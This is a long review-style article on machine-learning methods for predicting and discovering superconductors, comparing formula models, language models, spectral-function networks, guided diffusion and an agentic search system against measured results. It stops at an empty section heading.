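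Formula-based models can predict other properties too. Manium and colleagues trained one on 1,204 superconductors to predict the upper critical field, which matters for magnets. Its R² on a logarithmic scale was 0.67 with the formula alone, 0.69 with a predicted Tc as an added input, and 0.79 with the measured Tc instead.

### Language models

A language model can read the formula as text, so researchers don't have to choose which properties of the elements to include. In December 2025, Itani and colleagues fine-tuned five open models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Phi families, meaning they trained these general models further on examples of one task. Each example contained an instruction, a formula and the correct answer, such as 67.8 for the Tc of a particular cuprate. The group kept the original weights fixed and trained only small sets of added weights, so the training could run on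 a single graphics card.

The first task was to tell superconductors from non-superconductors, using 45,116 entries. The best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-14B, was right 91.1% of the time, compared with 91.0% for a random forest. The two models that the group also tested without fine-tuning were right only 53 to 56% of the time, because they labelled almost everything a superconductor. Itani and colleagues suggest that they did so because failures are rarely published.

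The second task was to predict Tc:

| Model | Input | Entries | R² | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | formula | 26,000 | 0.81 | 7 K |
| Mistral-7B | formula, crystal symmetry and pressure | 13,000 | 0.84 | 6 K |
| Mistral-7B | formula and full crystal structure | 7,000 | 0.73 | 4 K |
| Gradient boosting | formula | 26,000 | 0.86 | 6 K |

With the full crystal structure as input, the average error fell to 4 K, but R² also fell. This happened because most of the 7,000 materials with known structures have low critical temperatures, which makes small errors easy to achieve. The long structure files may also have made training harder. Gradient boosting on the chemical formula had a slightly higher R² than any of the language models.

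For the third task, the group reversed the problem, giving Qwen3-14B a target Tc between 5 and 200 K and asking for a composition. Of 15,680 answers, 27% were formulas absent from the training data. The group could check Tc only for the known formulas, and most of those had a Tc within 20 K of the target. The test therefore does not show whether the new formulas would superconduct.

Fine-tuned language models therefore performed about as well as older methods, but not clearly better. The models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of what the largest current models could do.

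### Predicting the spectral function

The third approach starts from the crystal structure and predicts α²F(ω), the electron-phonon coupling at each vibration frequency. The Allen-Dynes formula then gives Tc. The training data come from DFT calculations, so the model replaces the slowest step of the phonon calculation but doesn't change the rest of the theory.

The University of Florida group behind the linear baseline built its first such model, BETE-NET, in 2024. It is a graph network, which represents a crystal as points (the atoms) joined by lines (the distances between neighbours). BETE-NET joins atoms up to 4 ångströms apart. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that encodes its element and mass. The network repeatedly updates each atom's list using its neighbours' lists, then combines all the lists into one prediction. Its design accounts for how directions change when the crystal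 is rotated, so it does not have to relearn the same arrangement in every orientation.

The model outputs a curve of 51 points, spaced 2 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) apart from 0.25 to 100.25 meV. The group smoothed the DFT curves to fit this grid because a finer one would have required more trainable parameters than the data could support. The group had only 818 materials and trained the model on about 80% of them.

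With so few examples, the result depended heavily on the network's random starting values, so Gibson and colleagues trained 100 networks and averaged their curves. They trained each network on a random sample drawn with repeats, which contained about 62% of the training materials and left 38% for checking. They kept training long after the error on the held-back materials began to rise, normally a sign that a network is memorizing its examples. The error peaked and then fell, and in the network they examined closely, the second low point gave better predictions than the first. BETE-NET's mean absolute error for the critical temperature was 2.5 K.

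Its successor, BEE-NET, uses about 7,000 spectra from the dataset of Cerqueira and colleagues. In *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery*, Gibson, Hire and colleagues (2025) again trained 100 networks per model and kept 20% of the materials for testing. They also compared ways of scoring a predicted curve during training. Squared error, the usual measure, penalizes a peak at a slightly wrong frequency about as heavily as a missing peak. The earth mover's distance measures how much of the curve would have to move, and how far, to match the correct one.

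| Input | Score used in training | MAE for Tc | R² for Tc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal structure | squared error | 1.41 K | 0.55 |
| Crystal structure | earth mover's distance | 1.20 K | 0.66 |
| Structure and rough phonon data | squared error | 0.94 K | 0.76 |
| Structure and rough phonon data | earth mover's distance | 0.87 K | 0.79 |

The rough phonon data show how many vibrations the crystal has at each frequency. They require a DFT calculation for each material, but a much shorter one than the full spectral function does.

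BEE-NET is clearly useful, but the fall in MAE from 2.5 K to 1.20 K overstates the improvement. About 20% of the materials in BETE-NET's test set had a calculated Tc of at least 5 K, compared with about 10% above 5 K in Cerqueira's dataset. A low MAE is easier to reach on a test set with lower Tc values. The 1.20 K also equals the error of Model A in the example above, so R² is needed to show that BEE-NET has learned something.

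For screening, Gibson and colleagues chose the versions trained with squared error, which gave the fewest false alarms. On the test set, 84% of the materials that the structure-only version placed above 5 K had a calculated Tc above 5 K. But it found only 47% of all such materials, and the version with phonon data found 63%. Missing many of them is acceptable when there are plenty of candidates and each false alarm leads to a long DFT calculation. The group started with about 1.3 million structures and needed only 866 full spectral calculations, 741 of which confirmed a Tc above 5 K. The same filter would be a poor choice for finding a single exceptional material, because it could easily reject it.

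Other graph networks now predict the spectral function as well. For the molybdenum boride MoB₂, a model from *ALIGNN 2.0* (Lee, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) predicts λ = 2.70 and a Tc of 18 K, while DFT gives 2.77 and 19 K. The researchers also trained two networks to predict Tc directly, with different rules for which atoms count as neighbours, and applied both to 116,712 stable or nearly stable materials. The two agreed on most of the distribution, but one put roughly twice as many materials above 20 K as the other, which shows how uncertain the top of a ranking can be.

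### Why not predict Tc directly?

A single Tc contains little information. Two materials with a Tc near zero may have very different vibrations and coupling, but a model trained on Tc alone can't learn from the difference. The spectral function gives the model 51 numbers per material, even for materials that do not superconduct. Tc also depends exponentially on λ and μ* when coupling is weak. A network that predicts the spectral function doesn't have to learn this dependence, because the formula for Tc accounts for it, and the user can choose μ* afterwards. When a prediction is wrong, the spectral function shows which vibrations caused the error.

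*Designing High-Tc Superconductors with BCS-inspired Screening, Density Functional Theory and Deep-learning* (Choudhary and Garrity, 2022) compared three ways of predicting Tc with a neural network, using data on 626 materials. The mean absolute error was 1.84 K when the network predicted Tc directly, 1.77 K when it predicted λ and ω_log, and 1.39 K when it predicted the spectral function. These results support predicting the spectral function, but the test set was 5% of the data, or about 31 materials, so a few of them could account for the difference. Gibson and colleagues also found that 9% of the materials in this database had negative values in their spectral functions, which is physically impossible, and that nearly 8% were duplicates.

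The advantage of predicting the spectral function may disappear with more data. Pires, De Breuck and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Orbital-Projected Densities of States in Graph Neural Networks*, retrained BEE-NET's network on 34,880 calculated Tc values. The MAE was 1.58 K when the network predicted Tc directly and 1.86 K when Tc was calculated from a predicted spectral function. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second method, because the new data included hydrides with very fast vibrations. The spectral function therefore needed many more points, and the group did not adjust the network's settings for this. Still, the case for predicting the spectral function is strongest when there are hundreds or a few thousand examples.

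Pires and colleagues gained more by adding an input, the number of electron states near the Fermi energy on each atom, taken from a DFT calculation. This cut their network's error from 1.27 to 0.98 K, about as much as training on 1.8 times as many materials would. The gain makes physical sense because λ depends on the density of states at the Fermi energy.

### Limits inherited from the theory

The errors quoted for BEE-NET and similar models are relative to calculated Tc values, and their errors relative to measured values can be much larger. Choudhary and Garrity compared their own calculations with experiments on 14 known superconductors and found an average difference of 3.3 K. Their calculations, which used coarse settings and ignored spin fluctuations, gave 18.3 K for vanadium, but the measured value is 5.3 K. A network that reproduced these calculations perfectly would make the same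 error.

BEE-NET is also limited by its frequency grid, which ends at 100 meV (about 1,160 K). Semenok and colleagues estimate that a stable room-temperature superconductor needs phonons of 1,500 K or more. Gibson and colleagues say their models are unlikely to work for superconductors similar to the high-pressure hydrides without more training data. They think their present method could find a new ductile material with a Tc above 30 K. Such a material would be valuable for magnets, but it would be an incremental gain, as 30 K is still below the 39 K of MgB₂.

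More data of the same kind would not help with unconventional superconductors, because the spectral function covers only pairing by lattice vibrations. Given the crystal structure of Hg-1223, even a perfect version of BEE-NET would return the Tc that phonons alone could produce, not the 133 K at which the material actually superconducts. A search that uses such a model as its first filter will therefore discard a new cuprate, or a member of an unknown unconventional class, unless the material also has strong electron-phonon coupling.

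## Which superconductors have AI systems proposed, and which have been made?

AI systems have proposed tens of thousands of superconductors, but chemists have tried to make only a few dozen. Some systems use a model that predicts Tc to screen long lists of crystals. Others generate new crystal structures, and in one recent system a language model runs much of the search. Most systems look only for conventional superconductors, because their models learn from phonon calculations.

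### Screening lists of crystals

*Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (Pogue, New and colleagues, 2022) reports what the team calls the first discovery of a new superconductor guided by machine learning. A model predicted candidates, materials experts helped choose which to make, and the team used the measurements to inform the next round of predictions. Four rounds produced one new superconductor, in the zirconium-indium-nickel system. The team also rediscovered five known superconductors that were missing from the training data, which is a useful check because the model could not have memorized them.

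Lesser and colleagues trained a different kind of model on measured data, a Gaussian process. It estimates a material's Tc from the known values of similar materials, and the most similar ones count most. It also gives an uncertainty, which grows when the data contain nothing similar. To compare two crystals, the group described each one with histograms of the properties of neighbouring atoms. One histogram records the distances between neighbours. Another records the differences in their electron affinity, which is the energy an atom releases when it gains an electron. Apart from a term for crystal symmetry, the similarity of materials i and j is

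K(i, j) = Σₙ wₙ exp(−EMDₙ / ℓₙ)

where EMDₙ is the earth mover's distance between their histograms for property n. Training sets the weights wₙ and the scales ℓₙ. A small ℓₙ means that even a slight difference in that property makes two materials count as unlike.

The model reached an R² of 0.93 on 865 test materials. It still reached 0.92 with only four histograms, and the best sets of four all included distance and electron affinity. The model identified more than 1,000 possible superconductors in the ICSD. The group made one of them, PtPb₃Bi, and measured a Tc of 2.98 K. The model had predicted 2.93 K.

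Such close agreement on a single compound is probably partly luck. PtPb₃Bi was already in the ICSD, so its structure was known and only its superconductivity was new. It was the first known superconductor of its structure type, though, and *New Superconductors in the PtPb₃Bi Structure Type* (2026) reports that chemists have since found more by replacing platinum with other metals and varying the ratio of lead to bismuth. The model's most striking candidate, the nickelate SrNiO₂ with a Tc of 51.5 K, is still only a prediction.

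Gibson and colleagues worked from calculated data. They replaced some of the atoms in known metals with neighbours in the periodic table, which gave their spectral-function model, BEE-NET, about 1.22 million hypothetical compounds to screen. They added 85,700 metals from databases. Of the 741 materials that passed every filter, 69 had a calculated Tc of at least 20 K. For synthesis, the group looked for a fairly high Tc, a low energy above the hull and a parent compound known to be a conventional superconductor. They chose two relatives of the beryllium-niobium compound Be₂Nb₃ in which hafnium replaces some of the niobium.

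The first calculations gave a Tc of 14.9 K for Be₂Hf₂Nb and 7.5 K for Be₂HfNb₂. These values fell to 9.3 K and 5.1 K when the group used a finer grid and a μ* of 0.21, the value that reproduces the measured Tc of Be₂Nb₃. The samples superconducted at 3.18 K and 4.24 K, respectively, so the compound with the higher predicted Tc had the lower measured one. The samples' resistance hardly fell on cooling, a sign of heavy disorder. Hafnium and niobium atoms are similar in size and can easily swap places. The group also calculated Tc for other arrangements of the two metals in Be₂Hf₂Nb, and the lowest value was 4.2 K, still above the measured 3.18 K.

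### The kagome borides

SuperC, a consortium coordinated by Aalto University in Finland, aims to find a room-temperature superconductor by 2033. In 2026 it announced two new superconductors, YRu₃B₂ and LuRu₃B₂, which combine ruthenium and boron with yttrium or lutetium. Their ruthenium atoms form a kagome lattice, a flat pattern of triangles that meet at their corners. The consortium used machine learning to screen the whole family of kagome compounds with this 1:3:2 formula, then ran full calculations on the promising ones.

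*Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu₃B₂ and LuRu₃B₂* (Albu Mustaf, K. P. and colleagues, 2026) describes how Emilia Morosan's group at Rice University made both compounds by arc melting, which fuses the elements with an electric arc. X-ray diffraction showed the expected structure in both, with only a trace of leftover ruthenium. The resistance fell to zero, the specific heat jumped at the transition, and the samples expelled magnetic field from about 90% or more of their volume. Together, these measurements are stronger evidence of superconductivity than most AI-assisted searches have produced.

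The predictions of Tc were less successful. The calculated value was 3.37 K for YRu₃B₂ and 1.88 K for LuRu₃B₂, but the measured values were 0.81 K and 0.95 K. As with the beryllium compounds, the calculations put the wrong material first. The calculated λ is about 0.5 in both materials. At such weak coupling, a 10% error in λ changes the calculated Tc by roughly half, so modest errors in λ could explain much of the discrepancy.

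The screen had rejected LuRu₃B₂ because some of its calculated vibrations had weakly imaginary frequencies, which suggested that the crystal might be unstable at low temperature. The group made it anyway. It formed the expected structure and had the higher Tc of the two compounds. Most large searches apply the same stability filter, so they probably discard some real superconductors too.

The university's announcement attributes the superconductivity to electrons in flat bands. Albu Mustaf and colleagues calculate that the bands near the Fermi energy are not flat enough for this to matter much, and that the superfluid stiffness is mostly of the ordinary kind. In the announcement, Päivi Törmä, who leads SuperC, says that theory had predicted only about 20 of the more than 7,000 known superconductors, and that machine learning may let the team process billions of materials.

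### How guided diffusion works

Screening can only find crystals already on a list, while a generative model can generate new ones. Prakash and colleagues at the University of Florida used guided diffusion, a method adapted from image generators.

During training, a program takes known crystals and repeatedly adds a little random noise to the positions of the atoms, the shape of the repeating unit and the identities of the elements, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in each noisy version. To generate a new crystal, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise that the network estimates, until a crystal structure is left.

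The group first trained its network, DiffCSP, on about 1.9 million structures from Alexandria, a database of calculated crystals. This stage taught the network what plausible crystals look like, without any information about superconductivity. The group then trained it further on 7,183 materials, supplying each material's calculated Tc as an extra input through small added modules. The modules have no influence at first and gain it gradually, so that the network keeps what it learned in the first stage.

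The program can now make two noise estimates for the same half-finished crystal, one without a target Tc and one with it. Guidance exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

Here z is the noisy crystal, c is the target Tc, ε(z, c) is the estimate with the target, ε(z) is the estimate without it, and w is the guidance weight. Suppose that for one atomic coordinate the estimate is 0.50 without the target and 0.60 with it. At w = −1 the formula gives 0.50, so the target has no effect. At w = 0 it gives 0.60. At w = 2, the weight the group chose, it gives 3 × 0.60 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.80, which is three times as far from 0.50 as the result at w = 0.

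Guidance worked within the range of the training data. When the group set a target Tc of 10 K, the predicted Tc of the generated structures shifted clearly toward it. Guidance failed with a target of 110 K, which was far outside that range.

The group generated 200,000 structures and filtered them in stages:

| Stage | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 200,000 |
| Unique and absent from the Tc training data | 34,027 |
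| Metals more stable than their separate elements | 20,994 |
| Predicted Tc above 5 K | 10,877 |
| Within 0.2 eV per atom of the hull, by machine learning | 9,167 |
| Within 0.2 eV per atom of the hull, by DFT | 6,173 |
| Dynamically stable | 1,818 |
| Predicted Tc above 5 K, using phonon data | 1,365 |
| DFT-calculated Tc above 5 K | 773 |

The calculated Tc values went up to about 35 K. Prakash and colleagues reported a hit rate of 2.3%, about 135 times the rate for element substitution in the BEE-NET search. That rate covers only the 34,027 structures left after removing duplicates, and it drops to 0.4% when everything the model generated is counted. The stability filter was also loose, allowing nearly seven times the energy above the hull of Mg₂RhH₆, a hydride that still decomposed as the pressure was released.

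### Eighteen samples

To choose what to make, the group kept only the 455 three-element compounds. It dropped those that contain radioactive technetium and those with elements that would boil away during arc melting, which left 51. It then removed five variants of the A15 structure, the crystal type of niobium-tin, because researchers had studied that family for decades. Only two of the remaining 46 compounds were on or below the hull. The group made both, and 16 others that were between 0.03 and 0.14 eV per atom above the hull.

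The group first gave each sample a magnetic test that took about ten minutes and could detect superconductivity only above 4.2 K. Nine of the 18 passed, with Tc values from 4.8 to 9.7 K, all lower than the main predictions. The group then took X-ray patterns of those nine and of the two samples predicted to be stable. None of the 11 had the predicted structure. The group did not report X-ray results for the other seven, so the reported evidence does not fully support the common summary that none of the 18 formed as predicted.

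Most of the samples were solid solutions, in which different metals share the same crystal sites at random, or mixtures of such alloys with known compounds. The best of the nine, Nb₂TaZr, superconducted at 9.7 K, but ordinary niobium-zirconium alloys with the same simple structure already reach 8 to 11 K. By following the model's predictions, the chemists had therefore mostly found superconductors that were already known. The two samples predicted to be stable also turned out to be random alloys, and neither superconducted above 4.2 K.

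Prakash and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A compound's energy above the hull depends on which competing phases the database contains. For nearly two-thirds of the relevant pairs of elements, chemists know of no ordered compound, often because the two metals mix without forming one. A new ordered structure then looks stable because the database contains no competing compound to compare it with. The group suspects its model may be good at finding gaps in the data rather than compounds that can exist.

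### Steering away from disorder

In November 2026, Valentini and colleagues, from the same university, added a second target to the model: the probability that a compound will be disordered. A separate neural network, trained on about 120,000 measured structures, estimates this from the chemical formula alone. On known compounds held back from training, it is right about 90% of the time. With more than one target, the guidance equation becomes

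ε̃ = ε(x) + Σᵢ wᵢ [ε(x, cᵢ) − ε(x)]

where x is the noisy crystal and each target cᵢ has its own weight wᵢ. In this version a weight of 0 switches a target off and a weight of 2 doubles its pull, whereas a weight of 2 tripled it in the earlier formula.

The group set targets of 10 K for Tc and 1% for the probability of disorder, then generated 5,000 structures with each combination of targets. In the table, a structure counts as ordered if its predicted probability of disorder is below 20%.

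| Guidance | Median predicted Tc | Ordered | Ordered, with Tc above 5 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 K | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| Tc only | 8.5 K | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Disorder only | 1.0 K | 68.2% | 7.8% |
| Both | 4.1 K | 56.5% | 18.1% |

Guidance on Tc alone roughly halved the share of ordered structures, because most high-Tc materials in the training data are probably disordered. Guidance on both Tc and order raised the share of structures that met both targets from 2.4% to 18.1%. But only 59 of the 7,183 training materials meet both targets, so the model had few examples to learn from and produced more duplicates. The evidence for the rise in order is also partly circular, because the same network labelled the training data, steered the generation and scored the results.

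The more important test was a comparison with element substitution, which needs no generative model. The group passed about 100,000 structures from each source through the same filters:

| | Guided | Unguided | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable candidates with predicted Tc above 5 K | 32 | 20 | 34 |
| Share of all stable candidates | 11.2% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Candidates left without hydrogen or technetium | 13 | 9 | 30 |
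| Candidates suitable for arc melting | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Substitution did at least as well as guided diffusion. Guidance made a stable candidate more likely to have a useful Tc, but it cut the share of new structures close to the hull from 12.6% to 6.3%. Substitution had a lower success rate but made up for it by producing far more new compounds. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because all three sources started with about the same number of structures, and the 135-fold advantage does not appear in it. Generative models may still be useful for particular targets, but they have not yet outperformed substitution as a source of superconductors with a Tc above 5 K.

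Valentini and colleagues do not report making any of the new candidates. A filter that excluded every disordered material would reject the most widely used superconductor, the niobium-titanium alloy in MRI magnets, which is a disordered solid solution.

### Which predicted structures form?

Much of the evidence for filtering by disorder comes from an experiment by researchers at the same university. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. The compounds did not come from a generative model, and the experiment tested whether they would form, not whether they superconduct.

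| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same formula | 2 |
| A solid solution | 11 |
| A mixture of other phases | 11 |
| Something the group could not identify | 4 |

Eleven of the 34 compounds met three conditions: a predicted probability of disorder below 20%, an energy below the convex hull in the OQMD database, and no imaginary vibrational frequencies. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. Other groups could easily adopt these conditions because checking them requires no new DFT calculations.

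Several details weaken this striking split. The eight include two compounds that took a different structure from the predicted one and three that were already known. For three of the 23 failures, the X-ray patterns fit the ordered and disordered structures equally well, so those compounds might have formed. The group also drew its conditions from the same 34 results, so the conditions need to be tested on new compounds. Counting only new compounds with the predicted structure, the work produced three materials, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si.

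The databases are also a source of error. Of the 31 compounds that appear in more than one database, 14 are below the hull in one and above it in another. The disagreement reaches about 0.1 eV per atom for two of the titanium-platinum compounds. A search that relies on a single database will therefore repeat its mistakes about stability.

### ElementsClaw

In April 2026, researchers from Renmin University of China, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and other institutions presented ElementsClaw, a system in which a language model plans a search and runs specialized tools. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* describes the tools as versions of a single model, Elements, which has a billion parameters and was trained on 125 million arrangements of atoms in crystals and molecules. One version predicts Tc, one estimates stability and one generates crystal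 structures.

The search had four stages:

1. ElementsClaw predicted Tc for about 72,000 structures from two existing databases and kept the 1,524 with a predicted value above 4 K. OpenAI's GPT-5 then searched the literature on each of them. After manual checks, the list contained 158 confirmed superconductors, 385 confirmed non-superconductors and 981 materials with no clear answer.
2. The system trained a new version of Elements on the confirmed cases to classify materials as superconductors or non-superconductors.
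3. It applied this classifier to the 981 unresolved materials. The results pointed to compounds of zirconium and rhenium with either hafnium or vanadium.
4. It proposed specific compounds of these elements, and chemists made some of them.

The literature search was itself useful, because 66 of the 158 confirmed superconductors were missing from SuperCon3D, a database that links SuperCon entries to crystal structures. People also steered the process more than the word "autonomous" suggests. In a published dialogue, after the system identified zirconium in many promising candidates, the user asked which partner element scored best and chose the filters for toxicity, stability and ease of synthesis.

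ElementsClaw then screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of GPU time and listed 68,000 as likely superconductors. Many of these are probably false alarms. When the researchers compared the Tc predictor with the literature, only 15.9% of materials in the lowest range of predicted Tc were superconductors, although the share rose to 72.4% for predictions above 15 K. The classifier should remove some of the false alarms, but its reported accuracy is hard to trust. The researchers say they tested it on held-out data containing 155 superconductors, but they had only 158 in total, so the test data probably overlapped with the training data.

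The paper's abstract lists four new superconductors, with Tc values from 2.5 to 6.5 K, and the supplement includes two more. Zr₃ScRe₈, the best of them, came from the screen of 2.4 million crystals, while the generative tool proposed HfZrRe₄. Hf₂₁Re₂₅ was already in a database of measured structures, but not in the superconductivity databases. ElementsClaw predicted that Zr₄VRe₇ would have lower energy in a hexagonal structure than in the one listed in another database, and the chemists obtained the hexagonal form.

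Five of the six are versions of ZrRe₂ with some of the atoms replaced. In HfZrRe₄, for example, hafnium replaces half the zirconium. ZrRe₂ is a known superconductor with a Tc of 6.4 K, about 0.1 K lower than that of the best new compound.

As a test, the chemists also tried to make HfZrRe, which ElementsClaw had rejected as unstable, and it separated into different phases as predicted. Zr₂VRe₃, one of the system's top recommendations, formed the expected structure but did not superconduct in bulk. Its predicted Tc was 11.07 K, the highest exact prediction the paper gives for any compound they made. The researchers blame the failure on magnetism in the vanadium atoms, which the DFT training data did not capture.

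They applied their standard for bulk superconductivity unevenly. They rejected Zr₂VRe₃ because it expelled magnetic field from at most about 1% of its volume, but the figures for the six superconductors they reported range from 3% to 94%, after correction for the samples' shapes. A low figure can mean that the measurement stopped just below Tc, before the transition was complete, or that an impurity produced the signal. The evidence for the weakest of the six is therefore thin.

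### Predicted and measured Tc

The table lists the compounds from these searches for which measurements are available. For guided diffusion, the predictions assume μ* = 0.10.

| Compound | Predicted Tc | Measured Tc | Method | Predicted structure formed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YRu₃B₂ | 3.37 K | 0.81 K | Screening (SuperC) | yes |
| LuRu₃B₂ | 1.88 K | 0.95 K | Screening (SuperC), first rejected | yes |
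| Be₂Hf₂Nb | 14.9 K, later 9.3 K | 3.18 K | Screening (BEE-NET) | unclear, disordered |
| Be₂HfNb₂ | 7.5 K, later 5.1 K | 4.24 K | Screening (BEE-NET) | unclear, disordered |
| PtPb₃Bi | 2.93 K | 2.98 K | Screening (Gaussian process) | yes, already known |
| Nb₂TaZr | 19.6 K | 9.7 K | Guided diffusion | no |
| NbTa₂Zr | 15.2 K | 8.8 K | Guided diffusion | no |
| HfTa₄Zr | 13.7 K | 7.3 K | Guided diffusion | no |
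| Hf₂Nb₃Ru | 9.7 K | 6.8 K | Guided diffusion | no |
| MoTaZr₂ | 11.3 K | 5.9 K | Guided diffusion | no |
| MoNbZr₂ | 11.4 K | 5.7 K | Guided diffusion | no |
| Re₄TaZr | 18.7 K | 5.25 K | Guided diffusion | no |
| Mo₃NbRu₂ | 6.9 K | 5.1 K | Guided diffusion | no |
| MoNbRu₂ | 9.3 K | 4.8 K | Guided diffusion | no |
| MoNbTa₂ and MoNb₂Ta | 7.0 K and 6.6 K | none above 4.2 K | Guided diffusion | no |
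| Seven other compounds | 10.2–16.5 K | none above 4.2 K | Guided diffusion | no X-ray result |
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | above 9 K | 6.5 K | ElementsClaw | yes |
| HfZrRe₄ | above 4 K | 5.9 K | ElementsClaw | yes |
| HfZr₃Re₈ | above 4 K | 5.9 K | ElementsClaw | yes |
| Hf₃ZrRe₈ | above 4 K | 5.7 K | ElementsClaw | yes |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | – | 3.5 K | ElementsClaw | yes |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | 6.91 K | 2.5 K | ElementsClaw | yes |
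| Zr₂VRe₃ | 11.07 K | no bulk superconductivity | ElementsClaw | yes |

Where the table gives both an exact prediction and a measured Tc, every prediction except the one for PtPb₃Bi was too high, usually by about a factor of two. The guided diffusion samples did not have the structures that the Tc calculation assumed, so they are not a fair test of it. Selection also contributes, because researchers who choose candidates for their high predicted Tc tend to choose ones whose Tc the model has overestimated. The model behind PtPb₃Bi learned from measurements instead of calculations, which may have helped, but one compound is too few to tell.

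These results show that machine learning speeds up the search for conventional superconductors. The BEE-NET search needed the slowest calculation for fewer than one in a thousand of its structures, and ElementsClaw can assess a crystal in seconds, compared with about two days for DFT. Several of the resulting compounds are new, and their superconductivity is well documented.

The AI-proposed superconductors made so far are not close to the ambient-pressure record. The highest Tc among samples with the predicted structure is 6.5 K, compared with 39 K for MgB₂ and 151 K for the quenched cuprate. AI-assisted searches have also proposed hydrides, but Mg₂RhH₆ superconducts only under high pressure, and nobody has reported making Li₂AuH₆.

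This is partly because of what the groups chose to look for. Most of their filters required only a Tc above 4 or 5 K, and they made most of the samples by arc melting, which is quick and cheap but works only for some elements. Valentini and colleagues point out that their arc-melting filter would have excluded MgB₂.

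## Could AI find a class of superconductor unlike any in its data?

Most of the superconductors that AI has led chemists to make are close relatives of known ones. A room-temperature superconductor at ambient pressure would probably have to belong to a new class, because the record transition temperature for cuprates has risen little since 1993, and Gao and colleagues put the practical limit for conventional superconductors at 100 to 120 K. To test whether a model could find a new class, researchers can leave a known class out of its training data and check whether the model finds it.

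### Hiding a known class

Researchers usually test a machine-learning model on materials picked at random from their data, so a model tested on one cuprate has already been trained on many others. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018) used a harder test in *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?* They used a clustering program to sort superconductors into 2 to 10 groups by the similarity of their formulas. They then left out one group at a time, trained a model on the rest and tested it on the missing group.

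They tried a random forest, a linear model and a "lookup table" that copies the Tc of the most similar material in the training data. The figures below are correlations between the predicted and measured logarithm of Tc, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Random test | Whole group left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Lookup table | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Linear model | 0.76 | 0.30 |

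The random forest narrowly won the random test but lost the harder one to the lookup table, which can't extrapolate. Its high score in the random test therefore came largely from similar materials in its training data. Trained without high-Tc cuprates, the model predicted that YBCO, which superconducts at 93 K, would be a below-average superconductor.

Newer methods have the same problem. In November 2026, Manium and colleagues tested TabPFN-3, the pretrained network that predicts Tc from the formula, by leaving one family at a time out of the training data. R² for the cuprates, on a logarithmic scale, fell from 0.78 with every family included to −10.2 with the cuprates left out. The iron-based compounds gave a similar result.

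An R² of −10.2 means that the model's squared errors were about 11 times as large as if it had guessed the cuprates' average Tc every time. If cuprates typically differ from that average by a factor of two, the model's typical error would be a factor of ten, such as predicting 9 K for a material that superconducts at 90 K. R² is a harsh measure here, because nobody would know the average Tc of a new family in advance. Manium and colleagues explain that the model erred by applying the temperature scale of conventional superconductors to materials that do not follow it.

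The group also predicted the upper critical field. When the model had no data on the cuprates, its R² for them was −9.0. When it was given their critical temperatures but not their critical fields, R² rose to 0.4. A model may therefore help more just after someone finds a new class than before. That stage matters because most of the cuprates' rise in Tc came after the first discovery.

Lesser and colleagues say their model, which led to PtPb₃Bi, learned a "family-agnostic" link between bonding and Tc. When they fitted a line to predicted against measured Tc, the slope (ideally 1) was 0.98 for the mostly conventional materials, 0.95 for the cuprates and 0.90 for the iron compounds. But the training data contained all three groups, so the result shows that one model can describe several known classes, which is much easier than predicting an unknown one.

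### Predicting the past

Another approach is to train a model only on data from before a discovery. Konno, Kurokawa and colleagues (2018) did this for the iron-based compounds in *Deep Learning Model for Finding New Superconductors*. They wrote each formula into a grid shaped like the periodic table, so a neural network could learn from the positions of the elements. As examples of non-superconductors, they used tens of thousands of inorganic materials from a crystal database and assumed each had a Tc of 0 K.

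They trained the network on data from before 2008, leaving out two iron phosphides from 2006 that were early clues to the iron-based class. They then had it predict the Tc of 1,399 iron-based superconductors. Over about 130 training and test runs, the network predicted a Tc above zero for some of these compounds, and for some cuprates when the group repeated the test on them. The group concludes that a search guided by the model would have discovered the iron-based class.

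That conclusion is too generous, because a search depends on how candidates are ranked. The model predicted low Tc values for the iron compounds, and Konno and colleagues concede that these compounds might have been a low priority. In their ordinary search of the crystal database, the model predicted a Tc above zero for about 900 other materials, so a chemist would have had many other candidates to consider. A shallower network with equally good scores on the usual tests found no iron compounds, which is further evidence that those scores do not measure the ability to find a new class.

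*Accelerating the Search for Superconductors Using Machine Learning* includes a more recent test of this kind, on 27 superconductors reported after 2016. Its model classified all 27 correctly. But the test included only superconductors, so labeling every material a superconductor would have produced the same result.

Models are also poor at predicting Tc values above those in their training data, even within known classes. *AI-Driven Discovery of High-Temperature Superconductors via Materials Genome Initiative and High-Throughput Screening* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that trained models on materials with a Tc below 89 K and tested them on the rest. The best model had a root-mean-square error of 36.3 K, and a random forest had an error of 38.1 K. A random forest can't predict a Tc above 89 K in this test, because each prediction is an average of Tc values from the training data.

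Other algorithms can predict higher Tc values, but those values aren't necessarily believable. In *High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning* (2024), Lee, Hattrick-Simpers and colleagues trained a model on chemical formulas, reported an average error of about 5 K, and applied the model to some 153,000 known or calculated materials. The top candidate was a lithium copper fluoride, LiCuF₄, with a predicted Tc of 316 K, followed by a silver compound at 316 K and a platinum compound at 315 K. Some of the top candidates have large band gaps, so they are insulators. The 5 K error was measured on materials similar to the training data, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of a prediction more than 150 K above the Tc of any superconductor known at ambient pressure.

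### A region shared by cuprates and iron compounds

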